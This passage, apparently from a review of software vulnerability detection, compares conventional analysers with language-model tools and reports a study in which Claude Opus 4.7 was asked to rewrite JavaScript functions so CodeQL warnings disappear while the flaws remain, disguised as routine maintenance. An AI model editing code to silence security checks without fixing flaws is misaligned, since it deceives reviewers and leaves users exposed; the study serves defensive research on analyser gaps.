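A team gains by running both conventional tools and language models if they find different bugs. In the January version of their study, Li and colleagues found that the conventional tools added very little, because a language model system had also found most of the vulnerabilities these tools detected. The conventional tools contributed most on path traversal, where they found three vulnerabilities that no language model system had found. The specialised language model systems found many more that the conventional tools had missed.

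Snyk concluded, more favourably for its own tool, that the two approaches find different flaws. However, Snyk Code found 89 of the 108 flaws and Claude Code with Opus 5 found 85, so both must have found at least 66 of the same ones. Claude Code could have added at most the 19 that Snyk Code missed, and Snyk Code at most the 23 that Claude Code missed.

Snyk's earlier study, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), found that models were weaker at reporting missing limits on resource use, insecure connections, and repeated instances of the same path traversal flaw. This is plausible, since an analyser applies a rule at every matching place while an agent may stop after a few examples. But the study's list of flaws came from Snyk Code's findings, so Snyk Code's recall was automatically 100%. The study cannot show how many flaws Snyk Code missed, and some of the models' unmatched reports may have been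 flaws that it missed.

Conventional tools can also complement one another. Zhou and colleagues counted a function as suspicious if any tool for its language marked it. Recall rose from 38% to 50% in Java, from 44% to 56% in C and from 30% to 50% in Python, while the share of marked functions stayed below 8%. Each language had only eight to ten test vulnerabilities, so each gain amounts to one or two more vulnerabilities found. Their small language models marked far too many functions, so the researchers combined the models' verdicts to be more selective. This reduced the number of marked functions by 41% to 75%, but also lowered recall somewhat.

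### When a warning disappears

Teams that keep a conventional analyser often use it to block proposed changes that trigger a warning. Once the warning is gone, people assume that the flaw is too. Automatic code repair tools may rely on the same signal.

Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, tested this assumption on 172 correct CodeQL warnings about real JavaScript packages. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 each warning and asked it to rewrite one function to hide the flaw from CodeQL without removing it, while making the change look like routine maintenance. The model had three attempts per warning and no information about CodeQL's internal rules. It succeeded for 45 warnings (26%), and the researchers confirmed by hand that the flaw was still there in each case.

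When the same model refactored the same functions without being told about any warning, all 172 warnings remained. Ordinary refactoring therefore seems unlikely to hide a flaw. The risk is greater when a person or a repair tool keeps editing until the warning goes away, because some edits that remove the warning will not fix the flaw.

Cao and colleagues traced every lost warning to incomplete specifications of how library functions pass data along, mostly for functions that CodeQL already partly covers. Other analysers have similar gaps. ODGen, an independently built taint analyser, also missed the flaw in 74% of the rewrites that could be tested on it. In about half, CodeQL, ODGen and a simpler pattern-matching tool all missed it.

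Changes to how the code is written, such as adding intermediate variables, almost never affected CodeQL. By contrast, Ullah and colleagues found in 2024 that just renaming a variable or function could change a language model's verdict. Cao and colleagues did not test their rewrites on a language model, so it is not known whether an agent reviewing the same changes would have noticed that the flaws remained.
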